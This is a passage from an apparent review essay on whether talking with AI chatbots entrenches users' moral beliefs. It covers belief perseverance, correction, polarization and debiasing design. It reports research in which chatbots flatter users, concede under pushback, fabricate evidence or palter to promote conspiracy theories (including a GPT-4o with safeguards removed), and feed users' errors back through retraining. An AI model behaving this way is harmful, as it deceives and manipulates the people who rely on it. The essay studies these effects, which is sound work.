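The finding is tentative. The researchers had not planned the analysis, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and found no significant change in this disposition over the whole study. A third of the participants had dropped out, and the comparison with essay writers rests on a group of ten. The two essay groups began with only 58 people in total, so all the comparisons between chatbots and essays are rather uncertain. Also, 17.3% of those who were supposed to argue against their own view did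 not, which probably made that exercise look less effective than it can be.

The more immediate gains didn't last, or at least didn't carry over to other issues. At the start of the second session, people who had defended their own view felt as divided from their opponents as they had before the first, but the questions now concerned opponents on a different issue. Their opinions on three issues they had not discussed never changed. Zhu and colleagues measured opinions and feelings but not certainty, so they would have missed anyone who kept the same position and became surer of it.

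### What decides whether an objection works

These findings probably differ largely because some people were more committed beforehand than others. Participants in the trolley study were judging actions they had not taken themselves, and a third of them changed their answer after reading one text. Political views are closer to people's identities, and they changed only slightly. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats about real quarrels, eight rounds of criticism left people near the middle of the scale on whether they had been right. The studies differ in many other ways, but the role of confidence in the trolley study also supports this explanation. At 60%, the woman isn't especially confident, but she has a past action to defend.

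Better objections change more minds, but they may also make the people they don't convince more confident, and an average can hide this entrenchment. If ten users are all 70% sure of a mistaken conclusion, a good objection might bring seven of them down to 60%, while the other three think they have refuted it and rise to 80%. The average would fall to 66%, which looks like a success, but three people would have become harder to correct. The political experiments with chatbots that disagree with users can't rule this out.

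Having to answer the AI's objections has mixed effects. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI, reports an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem they cared about with a chatbot. People whose chatbot challenged them wrote longer and more developed replies than those whose chatbot validated them, and felt they had learned more. The researchers took this as a sign of deeper thinking. It could also be a sign that people defended their views more thoroughly, and the length of a reply can't distinguish between the two. In Tomaino's experiments, arguing back made people harder to persuade, and the AI lost its advantage over a human when participants received a message they could not answer. Yet Zhu and colleagues' participants had to answer the AI repeatedly, sometimes for a bonus, and still moved towards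 its position.

Hall and Hart's participants preferred the validating chatbot and were more inclined to use it again. An unmodified popular chatbot affected people in much the same way as the validating one. Experimenters pay participants to sit through a disagreement, but the woman can close the window or ask a different chatbot.

If she stays, a longer conversation gives the objection more chances to persuade her, but only if the chatbot keeps defending it. The AI in Zhu and colleagues' debates was instructed to keep trying to win, but ordinary chatbots often give in under pressure, as Pulipaka and colleagues found. Suppose the woman replies that her brother never rings anyone, and the chatbot concedes that this is a good point and that she clearly thought the matter through. She now believes she has out-argued a knowledgeable opponent, and Tormala and Petty found that people were surest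 of their views in that situation. The compliment also resembles the score of nine out of ten that Blankenship and colleagues' computer gave everybody. These results suggest that an objection the chatbot abandons too easily could leave her more entrenched than no objection at all.

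## Whether a conclusion reached with AI can later be corrected

Suppose the woman leaves her chatbot 75% sure that she did not wrong her brother, up from 60%. Her confidence rose only because he never answered the message in which she suggested a care home. A month later she finds the message in her drafts folder, unsent. He never received it, so his silence was not evidence, and she should go back to 60%.

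She may not go back. When the chatbot asked why her brother might not have replied, she said that he had always left hard decisions to her. Finding the draft doesn't refute this explanation, which still suggests that he would have accepted whatever she arranged. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

### Keeping the explanation without the evidence

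*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly regardless of their answers. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the results at random before the test. Participants understood this, but the false results still influenced how they rated their own ability. People who had watched the test and heard the explanation made the same mistake about the participants' ability. This mistake generally disappeared only when the researchers also described how such impressions persist.

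Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether explaining a finding makes people keep believing it. In their second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half read that the successful one preferred risk, and half read that he preferred caution. Some students wrote an explanation of the pattern before learning that the researchers had made up both cases. All the students then predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations. The table shows the average difference between the two predictions in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that students expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

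| What students did and learned | Read that the risk-taker succeeded | Read that the cautious one succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not learn that the cases were fictitious | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned it | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned it without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Learning the truth closed more than half of the gap among students who had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth of it among those who had. Each group had only ten students, and the effect of explaining on one of the three measures could be due to chance.

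Anderson and colleagues argue that people build an explanation to fit what they have just seen, and that the explanation then no longer depends on the evidence that prompted it. A student who has imagined a bold firefighter running into a burning building while a timid one stands outside will still find the scene plausible after learning that neither man existed. Nothing prompts her to imagine the opposite, a reckless firefighter who gets people killed. The researchers had already convinced half of the students that risk-takers do worse when a student from the other half warned them that the experiment would fail because they could never convince anyone of this.

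Keeping part of a belief can be reasonable, because a fictitious case may draw attention to a real mechanism or to other evidence that someone neglected. The woman may remember ten years of hospital visits that her brother left to her, and the unsent message has no bearing on those. But this can't justify the beliefs of both groups of students, since the true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than they originally thought.

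These results suggest that tools that ask users to explain things could make mistaken beliefs harder to correct. In the first of the firefighter experiments, students who offered a general principle held on to their belief more than those who only restated what had happened in the two cases. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but the difference could have been due to chance. If the pattern is real, "Why do you think he didn't reply?" is a riskier question than "What exactly did he say?", because answering it gives her a theory about her brother that she can keep when the facts change. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, likewise found that false information was harder to correct when people had come up with reasons to support it.

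### Withdrawing a claim and rebutting it

Telling people they have been misled often doesn't undo the effect. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 373 students a video of a theft, then asked questions that contained false details, such as a red jacket when the jacket was grey. About a week after the researchers revealed the deception, some students still reported the false details. In a second study with 439 people, a fuller explanation that named each false detail eliminated the effect. The warnings that failed to reduce biased autocomplete's influence on writers were more general than this explanation.

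*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections usually reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and that they work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. An AI that has the transcript of a conversation can give this explanation for every mistaken claim in it.

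### Correcting a belief that an AI produced

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested such a correction with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

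| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief, AI arguing for the theory | Change in belief, AI arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the AI was allowed to lie, it was about as good at persuading people of a conspiracy theory as at talking them out of one, even though a fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories as false. Participants also rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and no more biased.

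Afterwards, everyone who had talked to an AI arguing for their theory read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and which rebutted each false claim. This correction reduced belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That figure rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

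These results seem to contradict the firefighter experiments, but the corrections were different. The students learned only that their evidence was fictitious, whereas the second AI also gave people reasons to think the theory was false. Those reasons would explain how belief could fall below its starting level, which withdrawing the false claims alone should not cause. Participants in the AI experiments had also done little of the explaining themselves, typing about 120 words per conversation, compared with about 820 from the AI in the first experiment and 1,250 in the next two.

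The first conversation may still have had a lasting effect. In the first experiment, people who talked only to an AI arguing against their theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting level, while people who heard the case for it and then the correction ended up 5.8 points below. In the second experiment, the figures were 12.9 and 3.2. However, the correcting AI was meant to rebut particular claims rather than make the best case against the theory, so the difference may instead be due to a weaker correction.

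The circumstances were also unusually favourable to correction. Participants had started out unsure and had held their new belief for only a few minutes. They knew that they had probably heard false claims, and they were given the correction without having to look for it. But a user whose chatbot has sided with her without saying so is not told that it misled her, and her brother is poorly placed to correct her because he has not seen the transcript. The researchers did not check whether the correction lasted, though earlier work suggests that it could. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) describes an experiment in which a conversation with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months.

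### True claims and moral principles

Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was still about two thirds as persuasive as the standard version. Costello and colleagues call its method paltering, or using true statements to mislead, for example by leaving out context.

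A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four newer models without instructing the models to be truthful. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Companies can evidently build models that resist such instructions, though most of the models tested did not resist them.

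Restricting an AI to true claims reduces the damage to users' beliefs, but the damage that remains may be harder to repair, because a correcting AI has no false claim to rebut. If a chatbot tells the woman that she did most of the caring and that the home had only one free place, a fact-check may find both claims true. Whoever corrects her would have to know what the chatbot left out, such as the three weeks in which she could have rung her brother, and point it out.

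Some moral views may not rest on a checkable claim. Suppose she concludes that whoever does the caring may decide where a parent lives. Her brother can explain why he disagrees, but he can't show her a document that proves her wrong. Evidence seems essential to correcting conspiracy theories. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* reports that the effect of talking to an AI disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without rational arguments or evidence. But a moral objection can still contain a rational argument, so this finding gives no reason to think that moral views can't be corrected.

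### Moral conviction and resistance

People may also resist correction because they see their view as a moral one. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines a moral conviction as an attitude that a person sees as reflecting fundamental beliefs about right and wrong, rather than taste or convention. People tend to experience such attitudes as objective facts (a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues). These attitudes also depend less on authorities and peers. When the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, people's moral convictions about the issue were a better predictor of whether they accepted the decision than their earlier opinion of the court's legitimacy.

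The resistance can be quite weak, however. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, studied 163 students who opposed the use of torture on suspected terrorists. Each believed they were online with four other students, but the researchers had invented these students and made most or all of them support torture. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), participants' average answer moved from −2.28 before the session to −0.20 in front of the group, and was −0.23 when they then answered privately. Those with stronger moral convictions moved less, even after the researchers allowed for certainty, importance and religious belief. But moral conviction explained only another 2% of the variation in answers, and 80% of participants became less opposed to torture.

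This is evidence about social pressure, not about arguments. The imaginary students gave no reasons, and it may be sensible to ignore four strangers who merely state an opinion. Someone who ignores them might still respond to a good objection, so such studies don't show that people with moral convictions can't be reasoned with.

AI-assisted deliberation might strengthen a user's moral conviction, an effect the usual measurements would miss. Skitka and colleagues distinguish moral conviction from certainty, so two people could be equally sure of the same answer while only one sees it as a matter of right and wrong. They also describe a proposed process called moral piggybacking, in which people come to see an issue as moral by connecting it to a moral belief they already hold. If a chatbot asks the woman which principle is at stake, she might start to see the move as a carer's right rather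 than a practical decision made in a hurry. She could remain at 60% and still be less willing to compromise. She might also avoid her brother, since people with strong moral convictions about an issue prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by adding a question about moral conviction to their surveys.

### Changing a principle with one case

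People can revise a moral principle without anyone arguing against it. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied the principle that in life-or-death situations one should do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people agree with it, but most also think it is wrong to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, which the principle seems to require.

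In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of short stories. For some, the last story was the transplant case, and for the rest it had nothing to do with morality. Those who had just judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less, by 0.79 standard deviations. When 67 of the participants returned about six hours later, the difference was still 0.59. In a second experiment, some people rated the principle only after the delay. Those who had read the transplant case still agreed with it less, so they had apparently revised their view without anyone asking them about it.

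Horne and colleagues suggest that this worked because the conflict was between two of the person's own beliefs. People can dismiss a statistic as unreliable, but a judgement they have just made is harder to dismiss. In a comparable case for the woman, her brother would have done most of the caring and sold their mother's house without telling her. If she thinks that would be wrong, she has to either give up the principle that the carer decides or find a relevant difference between the two cases.

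She might well look for a difference. The researchers expect people with strong convictions, especially publicly stated ones, to deny that the counterexample applies. Their participants had no reason to defend the principle, and some may not have realised that "whatever means necessary" included killing a patient. About two thirds of the participants did not return, and six hours is a short time for a moral belief to last.

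A revision is also not necessarily an improvement. Some philosophers would keep the principle and reject the verdict about the transplant. A chatbot could use a well-chosen case to correct a user's mistake or to talk her out of a correct principle.

### The missing experiment

No experiment described so far has had people deliberate on a moral question with an AI and then tested, weeks later, how they respond to a good objection. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* both found that some of a chatbot's influence on moral judgements remained after two weeks, but neither study then challenged those judgements. Tamura and colleagues challenged people's judgements about the runaway trolley, but those people had formed them without an AI.

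The experiment could use a written family dispute in which one important fact later turns out to be false. Researchers would randomly assign participants to discuss the dispute with an ordinary chatbot, to think and write about it alone for the same length of time, or to give a quick answer. Three weeks later, these three groups would learn that the fact was false and read the same objection based on the truth. A fourth group would read the correct version from the start, and its opinions would show roughly where the other groups' opinions should end up.

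The researchers would have to measure resistance by comparing changes in odds, because comparing changes in percentage points could make a correct response look like resistance. Suppose the chatbot users are 85% confident in their conclusion when they meet the objection, and the people who thought alone are 60% confident. If the objection should halve anyone's odds, the chatbot users should fall 11 points, to 74%, and the others 17 points, to 43%. If the chatbot users fell only to 80%, their odds would have dropped by about 30% instead of half, which would be a sign of entrenchment.

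Some participants should receive a weak objection instead. Good deliberation should make people harder to persuade with bad arguments, so a chatbot that made users resist only the weak objection would have helped them. The strong objection would also need to contain something new, because people who have already considered a point and allowed for it have no reason to change their view when they hear it again. The researchers should also let participants decline to read the objection and count how many do, because someone who refuses to hear an objection is at least as hard to correct as someone who listens and disagrees.

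## Whether AI dialogue drives users apart or toward the same error

The woman's brother can consult a chatbot too. If it tells each of them that they behaved well, their views will end up further apart. If it tells both of them that whoever does the caring may decide where a parent lives, their views will end up closer together, but they will both be wrong if that principle is mistaken. The effect across millions of users depends on how far chatbots adapt their answers to each user and how far they favour the same answer for everyone.

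These two influences are separate and can act together. Suppose half of all users are, like the woman, 60% sure of the carer's principle, and the other half are, like her brother, 40% sure. The two halves start 20 points apart, and their average is 50%. A chatbot then gives each user an estimate, and the user moves halfway towards it.

| Chatbot | Estimates it gives (her half, his half) | Beliefs afterwards | Gap | Average |
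|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the user, favours no answer | 70%, 30% | 65%, 35% | 30 | 50% |
| Favours the principle, same answer for all | 70%, 70% | 65%, 55% | 10 | 60% |
| Favours the principle and adapts to the user | 90%, 50% | 75%, 45% | 30 | 60% |

A chatbot that adapts to each user widens the gap between users' beliefs, while one that favours an answer moves their average belief. If the principle is wrong, a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer reduces disagreement by bringing the brother's half over to the error. Researchers who measured only the gap would count this as a success. The proof that sycophancy leaves average belief unchanged applies only to the kind of chatbot in the table's top row.

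### Like-minded groups and chatbots

After deliberating, a group tends to end up at a more extreme position in the direction its members already leaned. Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, calls this group polarization and reports that hundreds of studies have found it.

In the 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained group polarization by the arguments that members exchange. Each member knows only some of the arguments on a question. If most members lean against gun control, most of the arguments they share will be against it, so they hear new reasons for the view they already hold. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) lists two further causes: people grow more confident when others share their view, and they adjust their position to keep up with the group.

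Some of this is reasonable. If five people start at 50% and each reaches 60% from separate evidence, they should be about 88% sure once they pool it (1.5⁵ is odds of 7.6 to 1). If all five reached 60% by reading the same article, they should stay at 60%. Groups go wrong when they count the same evidence more than once.

Polarization also depends on the setting. In *Deliberative Trouble*, Sunstein (2000) expected the largest shifts in groups that share an identity and meet regularly without hearing competing views. He noted that the political scientist James Fishkin's discussion groups, which receive material on both sides, do not systematically polarize.

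A sycophantic chatbot resembles a like-minded group because it offers mostly one side's arguments. But it can also give the other side's arguments, which a like-minded group may not know. This probably helps explain why the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people's views closer together even though it favoured their leanings. People converged more on tasks where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations, and in conversations where it supplied more facts. The time they spent chatting made no difference to how much they converged.

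Their experiment is less informative about whether dialogue moves users toward the same error. People who leaned towards a higher answer moved down by 0.11 standard deviations, and people who leaned towards a lower one moved up by 0.10. These figures pool thirty tasks, so if the chatbot moved everyone up on one task and down on another, the shifts would cancel out. Accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer, which is evidence against a shared error on those tasks but not on the moral ones.

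Several chatbots together can add social pressure. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents, which agreed with them on one issue and disagreed on the other. The content was the same however many agents delivered it, but people became more extreme when several agents agreed with them than when one did. They also moved further towards the agents' position when several disagreed with them than when one did. Participants described feeling pressure to fit in. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the agents' arguments and moved away from their position.

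The extra agents added no new arguments, so the extra movement was unjustified. Users who ask several real chatbots for a second opinion may make a similar mistake. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, so agreement among three chatbots may be weaker evidence than agreement among three independent advisers. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) warns that models may consistently amplify some values and suppress others. If they do, switching chatbots would not help the woman find the value she had neglected.

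### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

Users can also grow more hostile toward each other without changing their opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation reduces hostility when it breaks the usual link between someone's party and their opinions. In a preregistered experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue they cared about, wrote down their position, and then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

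The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Before the conversations, participants felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, on a 100-point scale. Relative to the comparison group, this gap was 5.3 points smaller among people whose chatbot was from the other party and agreed with them, and 3.1 points smaller among people whose chatbot was from their own party and disagreed with them. Both groups also thought the parties were closer together on the issue, by 9.6 and 4.6 points respectively. The other party's chatbot mainly made people warmer towards that party by agreeing with them, whereas their own party's chatbot made them cooler towards their own party by disagreeing, which is a more doubtful gain.

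A disagreeing opponent also reduced the difference in warmth, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't separate the effect of the unexpected conversations from any increase in partisanship caused by the agreeable ally. That ally is the closest of the four chatbots to a sycophantic one, and people liked it best. Participants whose own side disagreed with them were less satisfied, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

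The conversations did not measurably change how extreme people's positions were, whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed. This is some evidence against the worry that agreement drives opinions apart, though other experiments found that agreeing chatbots made people's positions slightly more extreme. Participants in this study, however, rated their agreement with a summary of their own words. Most presumably agreed strongly from the start, which left little room to become more extreme.

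When 1,627 participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. The exception was that people whose own side had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their own position.

Warmer feelings also don't mean that anyone has corrected a mistake. If someone in her brother's position told the woman that she had done nothing wrong, she might think better of him but be no more likely to notice that she should have rung. Other attitudes may not improve either. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people who defended their own view against an AI felt less divided from their opponents, but their support for democratic norms fell by 0.35 standard deviations relative to the few people who defended their view in an essay.

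### From the chatbot to other people

If a chatbot that agrees with its users made them less willing to listen to anyone else, its effect on a population could be larger than its effect on their opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot opposed whatever they argued, supported it, or gave one argument for each side.

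After talking to the chatbot, 59% of participants whose view it had opposed changed their answer, compared with 33% of those whose view it had supported and 31% of those who had heard both sides. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Surprisingly, a third of people changed their answer after hearing only agreement. Many participants probably had no settled view on the question, so the 59% probably includes some who would have changed their answer anyway.

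The students then talked to a human research assistant, who disagreed with them from a script and gradually moved towards consensus. Those who had talked to the supportive chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with this person, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing one. Open disagreement was about equally rare in all groups. An agreeing chatbot therefore seems to have made people more accommodating towards a critic, whereas people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became less willing to repair a quarrel after a chatbot took their side.

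The students may only have picked up the chatbot's manner. The researchers did not measure the students' opinions after the human conversation, which ended only once both sides agreed, so nobody knows whether the agreeable students had been persuaded. None of the students had wronged the research assistant, either. The analysis also treated 502 exchanges as independent although they came from 83 people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

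An AI can also take part in a group discussion. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 217 university students discuss whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Some groups had three students, and others had two students and a GPT-5 chatbot posing as a third. The chatbot either sought consensus or questioned what people said. Most participants did not realise it was an AI.

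After ten minutes, about a fifth of participants changed their choice. The estimated probability of changing was 30% with the questioning chatbot, 21% with the supportive one and 17% without a chatbot, but these differences could be due to chance. Discussions did drift less from one moral theme to another with a chatbot, by 27% with the questioning one and 36% with the supportive one. Jin and colleagues point out that a steadier discussion can signal premature agreement.

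It may also reflect one fewer student taking part. The measure compares only the first half of a discussion with its second half. Each group could stay on a different theme, leaving the students as a whole as varied as ever. To find convergence across a population, researchers would have to compare the groups with each other.

### When models learn from the people they influence

Suppose a woman and many other users tell a chatbot that carers may decide where a parent lives. The company trains its next model on those conversations, and the new model repeats the claim. The woman takes this for an independent opinion, although it comes partly from what she said herself, and becomes surer of her view. She then states it more firmly, and the company trains a later model on what she says.

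Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this loop into a mathematical model. An AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity, and all of them keep receiving new evidence. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The estimates settle on something other than the truth if

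(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, the condition holds once both weights are slightly above 0.1. Old beliefs then come back through the loop faster than new evidence arrives, so even unlimited evidence does not correct the error. Below that threshold, everyone reaches the truth. A chatbot with a billion users does not automatically meet the condition because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

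The result does not establish how large the error will be. Users in the model start with independent, unbiased evidence, so a large group would probably get stuck close to the truth, but with far too much confidence. The loop would entrench a serious moral error only if many users already shared it, as when many people believed slavery was acceptable.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents using the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. In each round, the agents consulted an authority, also simulated by that model, which could see all their opinions and summarised them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can make opinions converge on an extreme view. But no human took part, the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, and no new evidence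 came in from outside.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, followed individually, all six measures suggested a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

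These results are early evidence, and some other change around the same dates may explain them. The variety of concepts people discuss is also only a loose measure of the variety of their beliefs. People who all ask about abortion may disagree about it completely, and the data don't show whether anyone's view was mistaken.

Users can come to share an error without becoming more extreme. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who learn from their neighbours and from one AI trained on everyone's beliefs. Members of a majority mostly listen to each other, so the majority's mistakes already count for too much, and an AI that retrains quickly on current opinion feeds those mistakes back to everyone. They prove that if retraining is fast enough, no way of weighting the training data reliably improves on having no AI across the range of societies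 they consider. With slow retraining, some weightings do. Giving the minority extra weight helps when the two groups mix moderately but can backfire when they hardly mix. The model is purely theoretical, and its AI gives everyone the same answer, so it leaves out sycophancy.

### What one conversation can reveal about a population

The experiments measure people before and after one or a few conversations, while the predictions about populations concern years of use. How much the effects add up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose each conversation moves a user one point towards a chatbot's favoured answer. If half of the total shift fades before the next conversation, the total never exceeds two points. If only a tenth fades, it can approach ten. An effect that vanishes within a month, as most of those in Kim and colleagues' experiment did, could therefore still build up in someone who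 talks to a chatbot every day. It could also stay small, because an argument has less effect on a user who has already heard it several times.

One-session experiments also do not measure how people influence each other afterwards. The woman may repeat the carer's principle to her aunt, who has never used a chatbot, or her brother may talk her out of it. A small average effect on individuals could therefore grow or shrink as it spreads, and the experiments cannot show which. Qiu and colleagues suggest studying longer use with a browser extension that randomly alters the answers people get from their usual chatbot. Such a study would need to record users' average answer as well as the gap between them, and include some questions with known answers. Otherwise it could not distinguish a population that had learned something from one that had settled on the same mistake.

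There is reasonable evidence that ordinary chatbots can bring people's decisions closer together within a few minutes, but much weaker evidence about how they affect the variety of moral opinion over time. The effect may also depend on the subject. Models are more likely to correct a plain factual error than to challenge a user's account of a family quarrel, so they may bring people closer together on facts while driving the two sides of a quarrel apart. For example, a brother and sister quarrelling over a care home could both learn its exact cost from a chatbot, and each become more convinced that the other was to blame.

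## Which design features reduce entrenchment

Before siding with either the sister or the brother, a chatbot could have asked each for the best reason to think the other was right. Psychologists have studied such exercises since about 1980, and some reduce overconfidence without giving people any new information. Designers can also change what the AI contributes, such as which considerations it raises and whether it gives a verdict. Very little of the evidence comes from conversations with an AI about a moral question, so applying it to those conversations takes some guesswork.

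### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look mainly for evidence for the answer they have chosen. They gave 73 people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and said how likely it was to be correct, from 50 to 100%. They did only this for one set of ten questions, but for another set they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Listing the reasons markedly improved their calibration, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at least 90% likely to be correct.

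Participants spent about three minutes on each of those questions, which is a lot to ask of a chatbot user. A second experiment, with 200 people, tested shorter versions. After choosing an answer, participants wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. Calibration improved significantly only among those who wrote just a contradicting reason.

A chatbot that asks for one reason on each side may therefore achieve little. When people gave one of each, the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one. The woman might write that she did most of the caring, although her brother was busy. Asking another 44 people for a reason on each side before they chose an answer didn't help either. It seems better to ask only for a reason against the user's view, or to keep asking until the user runs out of reasons on both sides.

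Writing a supporting reason made no difference, probably because people had already thought of one. This is somewhat reassuring about Socratic assistants, since research on self-persuasion suggests that asking people to support their view can harden it. But these participants wrote only one reason, about an issue in which they had no stake, and a user defending her own conduct may produce many.

People also find the exercise difficult. Of the 66 participants asked for contradicting reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. People can write down a good objection and still give it no weight. In the first experiment, confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason for it (a correlation of 0.66) but had no relation to the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer (0.00). The exercise may help even less when people have a stake in the answer. Lawyers predicting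 how their own cases would end were no better calibrated after listing reasons they might fall short of their goals.

The exercise could also weaken sound convictions. Suppose a contrary reason halves the odds a user gives to being right. The woman's confidence would fall from 60% to 43%, and someone who is 95% sure for good reasons would fall to about 90%. If a contrary reason would have come up whether or not the user was right, this fall violates the martingale property as much as a foreseeable rise would. The exercise helps only if people start out overconfident. People were overconfident in the quiz studies that Koriat and colleagues review, where only about 75% of the answers they called 90% certain were correct, but nobody can calculate such a figure for family quarrels.

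Asking users what they don't know may be a safer exercise. *Known Unknowns* (2015) attributes much overconfidence to people's neglect of missing evidence. In its experiments, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative did, and left confidence roughly unchanged where people had not been overconfident. The exercise suits the woman's case because her account lacks the most important evidence. She does not know what her brother expected or whether he saw her messages.

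### Considering and explaining the opposite

People can also judge unwelcome evidence too harshly, as the students in the death penalty study did. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two remedies for bias in people who were judging new evidence on a social issue or testing an impression of someone's personality. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were prompted to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have given a study the same rating if it had found the opposite result. Considering the opposite corrected people's judgements more, probably because most people already think they are being fair, so an instruction to be fair gives them nothing to do differently.

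*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), a later test of considering the opposite, was less encouraging. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. People in the control group preferred to read material that agreed with them and judged it more favourably. Considering the opposite did little to change what people chose to read, though a message about social norms made their choices less one-sided. None of the three techniques tested significantly reduced the bias in judgement that Lord, Lepper and Preston had corrected. On this evidence, a designer shouldn't count on the exercise, although it takes users only a moment.

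Counter-explanation targets a different problem, explanations that people keep believing after the evidence for them is gone. This happened in the firefighter experiments, where students explained why risk-takers succeed or fail. When Anderson (1982) had people explain the opposite relationship as well, less of their original belief survived (*Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*). Koriat and colleagues describe a similar result for hindsight bias, people's tendency to think they would have foreseen what happened. Warning people about the bias and urging them to try harder did not reduce it, but having them write how they would have explained the opposite outcome reduced it greatly.

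If the woman has told a chatbot that her brother ignored her message because he leaves hard decisions to her, the chatbot could ask why he might have stayed silent even if he wanted a say. She might answer that he thought she resented his advice. She would then have two explanations, so if she lost the evidence for one, she could still consider the other.

But the exercise could also give her an unfounded theory about her brother. It is best saved for when she has already explained the other side. One alternative is probably enough, since struggling to find more could backfire.

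### Answering to someone whose opinion is unknown

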